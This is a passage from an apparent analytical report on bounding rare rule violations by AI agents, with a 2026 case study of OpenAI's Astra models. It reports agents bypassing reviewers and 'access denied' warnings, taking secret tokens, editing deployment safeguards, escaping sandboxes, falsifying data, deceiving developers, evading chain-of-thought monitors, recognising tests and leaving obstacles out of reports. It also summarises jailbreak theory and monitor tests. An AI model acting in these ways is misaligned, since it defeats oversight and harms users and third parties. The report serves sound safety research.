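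Developers can estimate $s$ by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a small set of trajectories. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such a set to correct the pass mark for a large test graded by a model, and finds that having to estimate the grader's error rates makes the test considerably less powerful. Suppose a grader catches all 20 violations in the labelled set. By the same formula as before, it could still miss about 14% of violations. Allowing for that, 3,000 clean runs support a claim of "under 1 in 860", with somewhat less than 95% confidence because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

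False alarms cause a different problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a model. If the grader flags a share $q$ of all runs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the compliant ones, the violation rate is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $q=0.5\%$, $f=0.4\%$ and $s=80\%$, this gives about 0.13%. If $f$ is really 0.5%, it gives zero. When violations are rare, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the result, so it's safer to have people read every flagged trajectory.

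A clean result can rule out more when the definition of a violation is stricter. For example, if the grader counts every attempt to get past the network block, not just successful posts, there are more events to find. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about graders that flag borderline answers.

### What the bound allows at scale

An agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking its rule on each task has a $1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or 63%, chance of breaking it at least once in 10,000 tasks. The table shows how often an agent could still misbehave after a test in which it never broke the rule.

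| Clean runs | Bound with a perfect grader | Bound if the grader catches half | Violations possible in 1 million tasks, perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 |

To claim even a 50% chance of no violation in $N$ tasks in use, a developer has to show that the violation rate is below about $0.69/N$, which takes roughly $4.3N$ clean test runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which more than a billion users run agents continuously, and even a one-in-a-billion failure rate would produce many failures.

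A clean result is also weak evidence that retraining has helped. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on a test of 520 prompts. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44% after a clean result. After 3,000 clean runs, that chance would be about 18%.

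Kaur also considers a better test, an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in an ordinary test of a 0.1% harm rate. These success rates are invented, and to measure real ones, a developer would need agents already known to be safe or unsafe. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence of safety when it fails.

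### Using the same test after every round

Suppose retraining does nothing, and the agent's violation rate stays at 1 in 1,000. The developer runs 1,000 new tests after each round of retraining and stops once a round of tests shows no violations. Each round has a 37% chance of being clean, so the chance of a clean result within five rounds is about 90%. With 3,000 tests per round, the agent has a 5% chance of passing each round and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds.

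The developer can correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% error among the rounds. With ten rounds planned, each gets 0.5%, and supporting a claim of "under 1 in 1,000" then takes about 5,300 clean runs in a single round.

That correction accounts only for luck. If the developer trains on the test tasks, or uses the scores to choose the data, the penalty or the checkpoint, later results no longer measure how the agent performs on tasks it hasn't seen. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already adjusted to pass a test that allows no failures. Such a system would be expected to pass whether or not it is reliable elsewhere. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of tasks for the final claim and using it once.

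### Tasks that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent chance to fail. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 tasks attempted 30 times each, and an agent that complies on a task once always does so, there are only 100 independent results. The bound is then 3% instead of 0.1%. The correct bound will usually lie between the two, and the developer can get closer to 0.1% by running 3,000 different tasks once each. Even those tasks may overlap if one model wrote them all from a few templates.

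*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows how much the upper bound on a failure rate can depend on whether the test runs are independent. It re-ran solutions written by coding agents under more restrictive conditions, to see whether any that had passed would now fail. None did. By the published figures, one group consisted of 59 solutions to 25 tasks. If all the solutions were independent, the upper bound on their failure rate was 4.95%. If only the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a failure was 11.29%.

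Another 13 solutions in that group couldn't be evaluated, and counting them as failures raised the bound on solutions to 27.17%. Agent tests have the same problem when runs crash or time out, because a run that stops before the agent reaches the blocked upload can't be counted as clean.

### Tasks unlike the ones tested

More runs can't make up for kinds of task that weren't tested. In a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm false data would do. From the second set alone, a developer could claim a rate below about 1 in 6,700. The rate in the first set was about 1 in 590, more than eleven times as high, on nearly the same task. Apollo also considers these low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognised that it was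 being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found an even larger difference. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

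Results also vary by restriction. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a planted server that would have given it the answer to a hacking problem. But when it encountered warnings such as "access denied" in office tasks, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs. OpenAI notes that the clean result covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

A developer can combine bounds from several kinds of task by weighting each by its share of real work. An untested kind has a bound of 100% unless other evidence supports a lower one. If the tests support a bound of 1 in 1,000 but leave out tasks that make up 2% of the work, the overall bound is about 2.1%, almost all of it from the untested tasks.

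The risk of a violation also depends on how long the run is. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 one-hour runs contain a violation, and the risk is the same in every hour, then fewer than about 1 in 100 ten-hour runs will contain one. The later hours may well be riskier than the first, since OpenAI's long-running model got worse at remembering its instructions as runs went on.

### Passing only if every attempt fails

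An attacker needs to succeed only once, so some tests score a model on its worst result. In the multi-turn jailbreak tests for Astra, an attacking model changes its approach based on the answers it gets. For a budget of $n$ attempts, OpenAI counts the tested model as passing only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. As with repeated prompt injections, even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the tested model passes only 37% of the time at $n=100$.

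The system card also gives worst-case figures for prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, used 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. An attack succeeded against Astra at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It's hard to extrapolate from 15 attempts per scenario to 1,000. If the 8.5% means that each attempt has a 0.59% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed in 99.7% of scenarios. If it means that attempts always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, 1,000 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5% of scenarios. Testers can tell these cases apart by plotting the share of scenarios with at least one success against the number of attempts.

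Worst-case scoring is also useful where there is no attacker. In the earlier example, the agent's 0.1% violation rate comes entirely from one task in 100, where it breaks the rule 10% of the time. If testers run each task 30 times and require every run to comply, that task has a 96% chance of failing, which would show them where the violations occur. A company that has an agent do the same job every night is effectively running the same kind of repeated test.

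### Forecasting beyond the test

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary tests, including OpenAI's simulated deployment, become less precise as the events they measure become rarer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test prompt. A prompt that gets a clean response may still have, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a violation. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they found that the largest values across prompts grow fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases.

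The method forecasts $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. It converts each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test against $\log n$, and extends that line to larger $n$. Under this fit, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is 0.001% and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.1%. The value of $-\log Q$ has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts would reduce it to 4.1 and then 2.5, so the forecast is about 1.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 8% for the worst in 100,000. Even if all 1,000 test prompts looked fairly safe, the developer would learn that a larger set would probably include a much worse one.

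Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the scores on 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of a factor of about 20 when they started from 1,000 test prompts.

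The tests closest to rogue behaviour used multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given 100,000 different system prompts and chose between actions such as accepting a shutdown and avoiding it. When the bad answer was not the more likely one on any test prompt, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect open-ended behaviour.

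Applying the method to agents would also take much more computation. In most of the original experiments, researchers could read the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model. An agent can publish results in countless ways, so a developer would have to repeat each task and count violations. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would produce 100,000 trajectories, though the developer could stop early on tasks that look safe. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they address the problem of scale but not unfamiliar tasks.

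Another approach makes violations more common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) constructs an unsafe version of the model, samples outputs from it and weights each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With $P$ for the original model, $U$ for the unsafe one and $y_i$ for the $N$ sampled outputs, the estimate is

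$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i\text{ harmful}}\frac{P(y_i)}{U(y_i)}$$

This method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes another risk. If the unsafe version rarely misbehaves in the ways the original would, a few very large importance weights can dominate the estimate, or the estimate can collapse. In the posting task, an unsafe copy trained to upload to public repositories might never leave a script to run overnight. The developer would then probably underestimate how often the original agent does that.

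### Whether someone can prompt out what remains

A low average violation rate is compatible with prompts on which the agent almost always misbehaves. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, $P_-$, and a well-behaved part, $P_+$:

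$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. An attacker writes sentences that the bad part would be much more likely to produce than the good part. Each one shifts the mixture towards the bad part, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If $\beta$ measures how strongly the two parts differ per sentence, a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

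sentences is enough to bring the model's expected behaviour score within $\epsilon$ of the limit that defines the bad part.

Training the problem away looks difficult because the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad part becomes rarer. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\log(1/\alpha)=18$, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker needs about 4.3 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Sampling several answers and choosing the best-behaved one also adds only a logarithmic term, but a protective system prompt makes the attacker's prompt grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

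Besides a nonzero chance of bad behaviour, the proof requires that the bad part of the model stay bad whatever the prompt and remain distinguishable from the good part as the text gets longer. Nobody knows how to extract such parts from a real model. Wolf and colleagues approximated a bad part by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. This supports the mechanism for one trait in one older model, but it doesn't show that every rare violation behaves this way.

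For agents, the result applies most directly to malicious users and, to a lesser extent, to people who plant text in files or web pages. It assumes that the weights stay fixed and that the attacker can choose the prompt freely, so a limit on untrusted text or a filter in front of the model can interfere with the attack. When an agent goes rogue on legitimate work, nobody is choosing words to bring out the bad part. A weaker version of the effect may still occur, because an agent reads its own earlier steps. Wolf and colleagues show that a model's good replies make it harder to mislead later in a conversation. By the same reasoning, one small workaround could make the next more likely, but they didn't test this on agents.

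### Deriving a bound from the training itself

Testing can't feasibly establish extremely low rates, so some researchers would like to derive a bound from how the agent was trained. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what that would require in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs is for an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

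In debate training, one copy of a model argues for an answer and another challenges it. A judge decides who is right, and RL rewards the winner. The hope is that humans can judge the remaining small disagreements even when they couldn't judge the whole answer. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point, the agent is wrong in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
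3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim affects how long to train, because flattening rewards don't always mean that training has converged. An agent's rewards can also level off because it avoids trying certain strategies, which training then never reinforces. Buhl and colleagues call for evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards in this way, and say nobody yet knows how to get it robustly. The second claim also requires good human judgement and a form of debate that a dishonest debater can't win with an argument too complicated to refute.

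For the fourth claim, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per session, has an error rate of 0.1% and needs ten bad actions in a session to sabotage a paper without being noticed. It averages one error per session, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a session is about 1 in 9 million. But if the agent behaves perfectly in 99 sessions and makes 100 bad actions in the hundredth, the chance of sabotage is 1 in 100 with the same average error rate. A bound on the average is therefore useful only with a limit on how errors cluster. Buhl and colleagues try to provide that limit by retraining the agent during deployment and resetting the data centre so that sessions can't coordinate, though they acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset.

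The argument covers few of today's agents. The posting task fails the fourth claim because a single public post can do the harm, and retraining the agent afterwards can't reliably undo it. An agent with access to email or production servers can take many actions that do this kind of harm. Buhl and colleagues also define honesty as giving correct answers, and they leave open how far honest answers lead to aligned actions.

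Continued training also complicates testing, because the rule of three applies to one fixed agent. After each update, the earlier clean runs come from a model that is no longer in use. The safety claim would then have to rest on the debate argument, which Buhl and colleagues conclude isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for justifying a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

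## Deciding when to stop training and release the agent

After several rounds of training, the agent in the posting task has gone a few thousand test runs without a public post. Another round might make it safer, but these tests could no longer show the difference. The developer has to decide whether to release the agent, give it to a few users first, or train it again.

On 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to stop training GPT-6 Astra and release it. The company published much of the evidence behind the decision.

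### A test informed by the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models had never solved most of the problems that came up on the agents' message board during that incident, so OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat under similar pressure. The test used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the test. Attacking that infrastructure was outside the task but only about as hard as one of ExploitGym's easier problems.

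OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol, run at maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs, while Astra mounted none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48%. The announcement's scores are maximums over all reasoning settings. If "maximum" means the best result, the 48% may come from a lower setting at which Sol attacked less often.

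OpenAI reports percentages without the number of runs, but the percentages imply a minimum. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, so there were at least 75. By the rule of three, if there were 75 runs without an attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 4%. OpenAI also says that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which implies at least 400 cases. If all 400 used the same settings and none included an attack, the limit would fall to about 0.75%. Both limits assume independent runs, which is generous for a test with only two planted services. Even so, 4% is far below Sol's rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

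On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that it had built no training tasks to target this test or reproduce the incident, but that training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. The test therefore checks whether the agent also avoids such behaviour when it has an unfamiliar opportunity for it.

The table shows how often each model failed this test and four others:

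| Failure | Relation to Astra's training | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the planted services | No training tasks aimed at the test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | OpenAI wrote the test after training | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning such as "access denied" | OpenAI wrote the test after training | 64% | 19% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to draw out the behaviour | 52% | 0% |
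| Causing an unintended outcome in office software | Training covered care with consequential actions | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The automatic reviewer is a second model, called Auto-review, that checks commands an agent tries to run outside its sandbox. In most of its failures there, Sol retried a command similar to one the reviewer had refused. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up.

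The tests on reviewer refusals and on warnings are the best evidence that the improvement generalises, because OpenAI wrote them after training had ended. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer, but it worked around 19% of the warnings. OpenAI notes that the warnings mostly concern low-stakes situations, where a workaround can look like ordinary persistence. The blocked upload in the posting task is more like those warnings than like a server the agent has to hack, so the 19% figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle it.

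### Simulated work and outside testers

In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra and Sol redo only the last turn of its staff's coding tasks. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Because these counts are small, the true drop could be anywhere between about 30% and 70%. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

OpenAI's examples resemble the running example. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In a third case, it set up an hourly helper with every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although it was flagged less often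 overall.

Because the simulation regenerated only the last turn, it can't show what Astra would do after hours of acting on its own earlier decisions. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, but Astra may also have recognised tests without mentioning it.

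Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In Apollo's simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. The 95% intervals are about 27% to 46% for Sol and 0.10% to 0.27% for Astra, so even at the least favourable ends of both intervals, Astra's rate is about 100 times lower. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. It also said it was aware of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary work.

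The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less favourable results. When Astra's instructions didn't mention internet access, it attacked out-of-scope targets in 12% of the simulated hacking runs, and some of the attacks were elaborate. Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

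The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives two more AISI figures. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, Sol. The 29.2% must come from different runs or a different counting method than the 12%, so the two can't show a trend. The comparison with Sol matters more, because here Astra did worse by completing the attack more often. AISI published these figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

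### The argument for releasing Astra

In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the case for release is that Astra is better aligned than Sol and resists attackers better, and that a monitor watches its tool use in deployment. Comparing a new model with the previous one is reasonable if it will do the same work. But Astra is also OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The expected harm is roughly

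$$\text{number of tasks}\times\text{violation rate}\times\text{average damage per violation}$$

The alignment tests measure only the violation rate. If Astra commits serious violations half as often as Sol but each violation does three times as much damage, its expected harm is 50% higher. People will probably also give a more capable agent more tasks.

OpenAI uses monitoring to limit the damage, but its results show that Astra is harder to monitor. When asked to control some feature of its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of its systems and hide the sabotage. A specialised monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught nearly every case, but the production monitor sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page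 the security team.

OpenAI says it is still confident in the release because Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol. Part of the evidence for this comes from the simulation, where the monitor relied on the chain of thought. The tests on planted services and office software are firmer evidence because they concern what the agent did. Together, the results make it likely that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in most of the situations OpenAI tried. They don't show that its violation rate is low enough for unmonitored work, and OpenAI didn't release it for that use.

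OpenAI also says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalises. It doesn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't check whether a later model has crossed it.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

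OpenAI was therefore willing to delay a release over alignment results. The case also shows why developers can't assume a clean result will hold for the next model. Astra had a clean score of zero on a test of staying within its authorised target, but the next version had trouble with scope. The tests may have become harder, so the training had not necessarily become worse.

By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes the system card's comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The new model performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when it refuses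 high-risk requests.

Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His point about tests is persuasive, since GPT-6.2 seems to recognise more of its tests. Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide a gradual decline. If a developer accepts a 10% increase in the violation rate at each of seven releases, the rate nearly doubles.

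### Pausing a training run

OpenAI also had to decide several times in 2026 whether to continue training at all. The table shows what it stopped and what it did, or said it needed, before restarting:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | A more secure way to run code and a review of each workload |
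| Two weeks, announced in August | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs, tests of the safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no internet access |

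According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, only the largest run had to wait for evidence about how the models behave. The other conditions concerned where the models ran and who was watching them. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused training in September after a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI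 said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing. There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in training may not have finished its safety training, so it makes sense to base the decision to restart training on evidence about containment. But a restart shows only that OpenAI trusts the barriers more, and the agent may be just as inclined to test them as before.

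METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

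Training without the internet also changes the tasks. To train the posting rule offline, a developer has to build an imitation of the public website that is realistic enough to teach the agent something about real sites. The imitation also protects other people if the agent breaks the rule and posts on it.

### Who has to prove what

In August, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing tool-using training runs and tests of models at Sol's level or above. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

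In the September incident, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July intrusion through the expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September result is stronger evidence because OpenAI already knew about the July intrusion when it expanded the monitoring. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of a command, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in November.

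These rules respond to something that has already gone wrong. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

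The proposed guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several that bear on guardrails:

- Clean the training data so that it doesn't reward exploits, and adjust graders to penalise agents that try them.
- Track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block progress.
- Keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.
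- Attack the sandboxes with checkpoints from the current run.
- Store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.
- Pause a run automatically when a high-priority alert goes off.

A threshold for how often the model recognises tests is a useful addition because it limits how much a developer can rely on a clean result. If a model says it suspects it is being tested in half of its tests, the developer has to improve the tests before using them to justify the next stage. The threshold would backfire if the developer met it by training the model to stop mentioning tests.

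*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes AI safety cases for coming too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply during training, but they cover only RL training and don't specify what evidence is enough for release.

*Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model can reach more of the outside world, OpenAI has to rely more on evidence about how the model itself behaves. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests that could block its use and then go through a period of restricted deployment.

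A developer could treat the posting agent the same way. A 1% violation rate might be acceptable while the agent can reach only an imitation website, but unacceptable once it can publish on a real one. The developer could then stop training at different points depending on what the agent will have access to.

### Other developers and outside assessors

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. The tests behind those conditions try to bring out everything a model can do. An agent could pass them and fail a test of how often it breaks a rule, or the reverse.

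Some AI companies' safety plans also addressed misaligned behaviour. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind planned to have its safety councils or other governing bodies review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

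Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, Anthropic could stop training at a given violation rate one year but not the next, depending on what other companies are doing.

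OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine four claims:

1. Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training. These checks are close to what a release decision needs, and METR's is hard to do without access to training data and checkpoints.

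The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements give them less. Still, an assessor that can disclose what it couldn't examine gives outsiders more information than the developer's report alone.

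### Learning from limited use

OpenAI releases a model to a few monitored users, corrects what goes wrong and then widens access. The main argument for doing this is that tests cover only the failures somebody thought to look for, which is why OpenAI missed its long-running model's workarounds.

Data from real use can also show that tests are too pessimistic. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about graders respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them. If the same gap exists for Astra, its 19% rate of working around warnings may overstate how often it does so in real use.

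A larger limited release can find rarer failures. If staff give the agent 10,000 tasks, they will almost certainly run into a failure that happens once in 1,600 tasks, which is about how often Astra drew serious flags in the simulation. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks, the chance is only about 10%. The approach also assumes that someone notices each failure and can undo the damage. Staff can reverse an unwanted change to a test database, but they can't undo the damage from results the agent has already published.

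### Fixing symptoms

A more pessimistic view is that each round removes the behaviour that testers noticed and leaves its cause in place. OpenAI's own account of misbehaviour in coding gives this view some support. OpenAI generally attributes the problem to a mix of eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. RL for finishing difficult tasks can keep rewarding both. A developer who penalises public posts would then expect the same eagerness to lead the agent to borrow a credential or edit a deployment script instead.

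New forms of unauthorised behaviour kept appearing. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of such behaviour during training or testing. In one, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI presented these as individual cases that don't show how common such behaviour is.

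The Astra results don't fit the strong form of this view, though. If training removed only the behaviours it targeted, Astra should have done no better than Sol on tests that OpenAI wrote afterwards. But Astra failed to respect warnings 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol, and it no longer tried to get round the reviewer, so more than the targeted behaviours had changed. A weaker version is still plausible, in which training reduces the eagerness without removing it, and more capable models act on what is left in new ways. The trouble with scope in GPT-6.1 and the unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2 fit that version, but they could have other causes.

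If the agent still breaks a rule in a few situations, the developer can add those situations to the next round of training. If the failures all stem from the reward, the developer has to change how graders score ordinary work. More rounds with the same graders might strengthen the habit the developer is trying to remove.

### Limits outside the model

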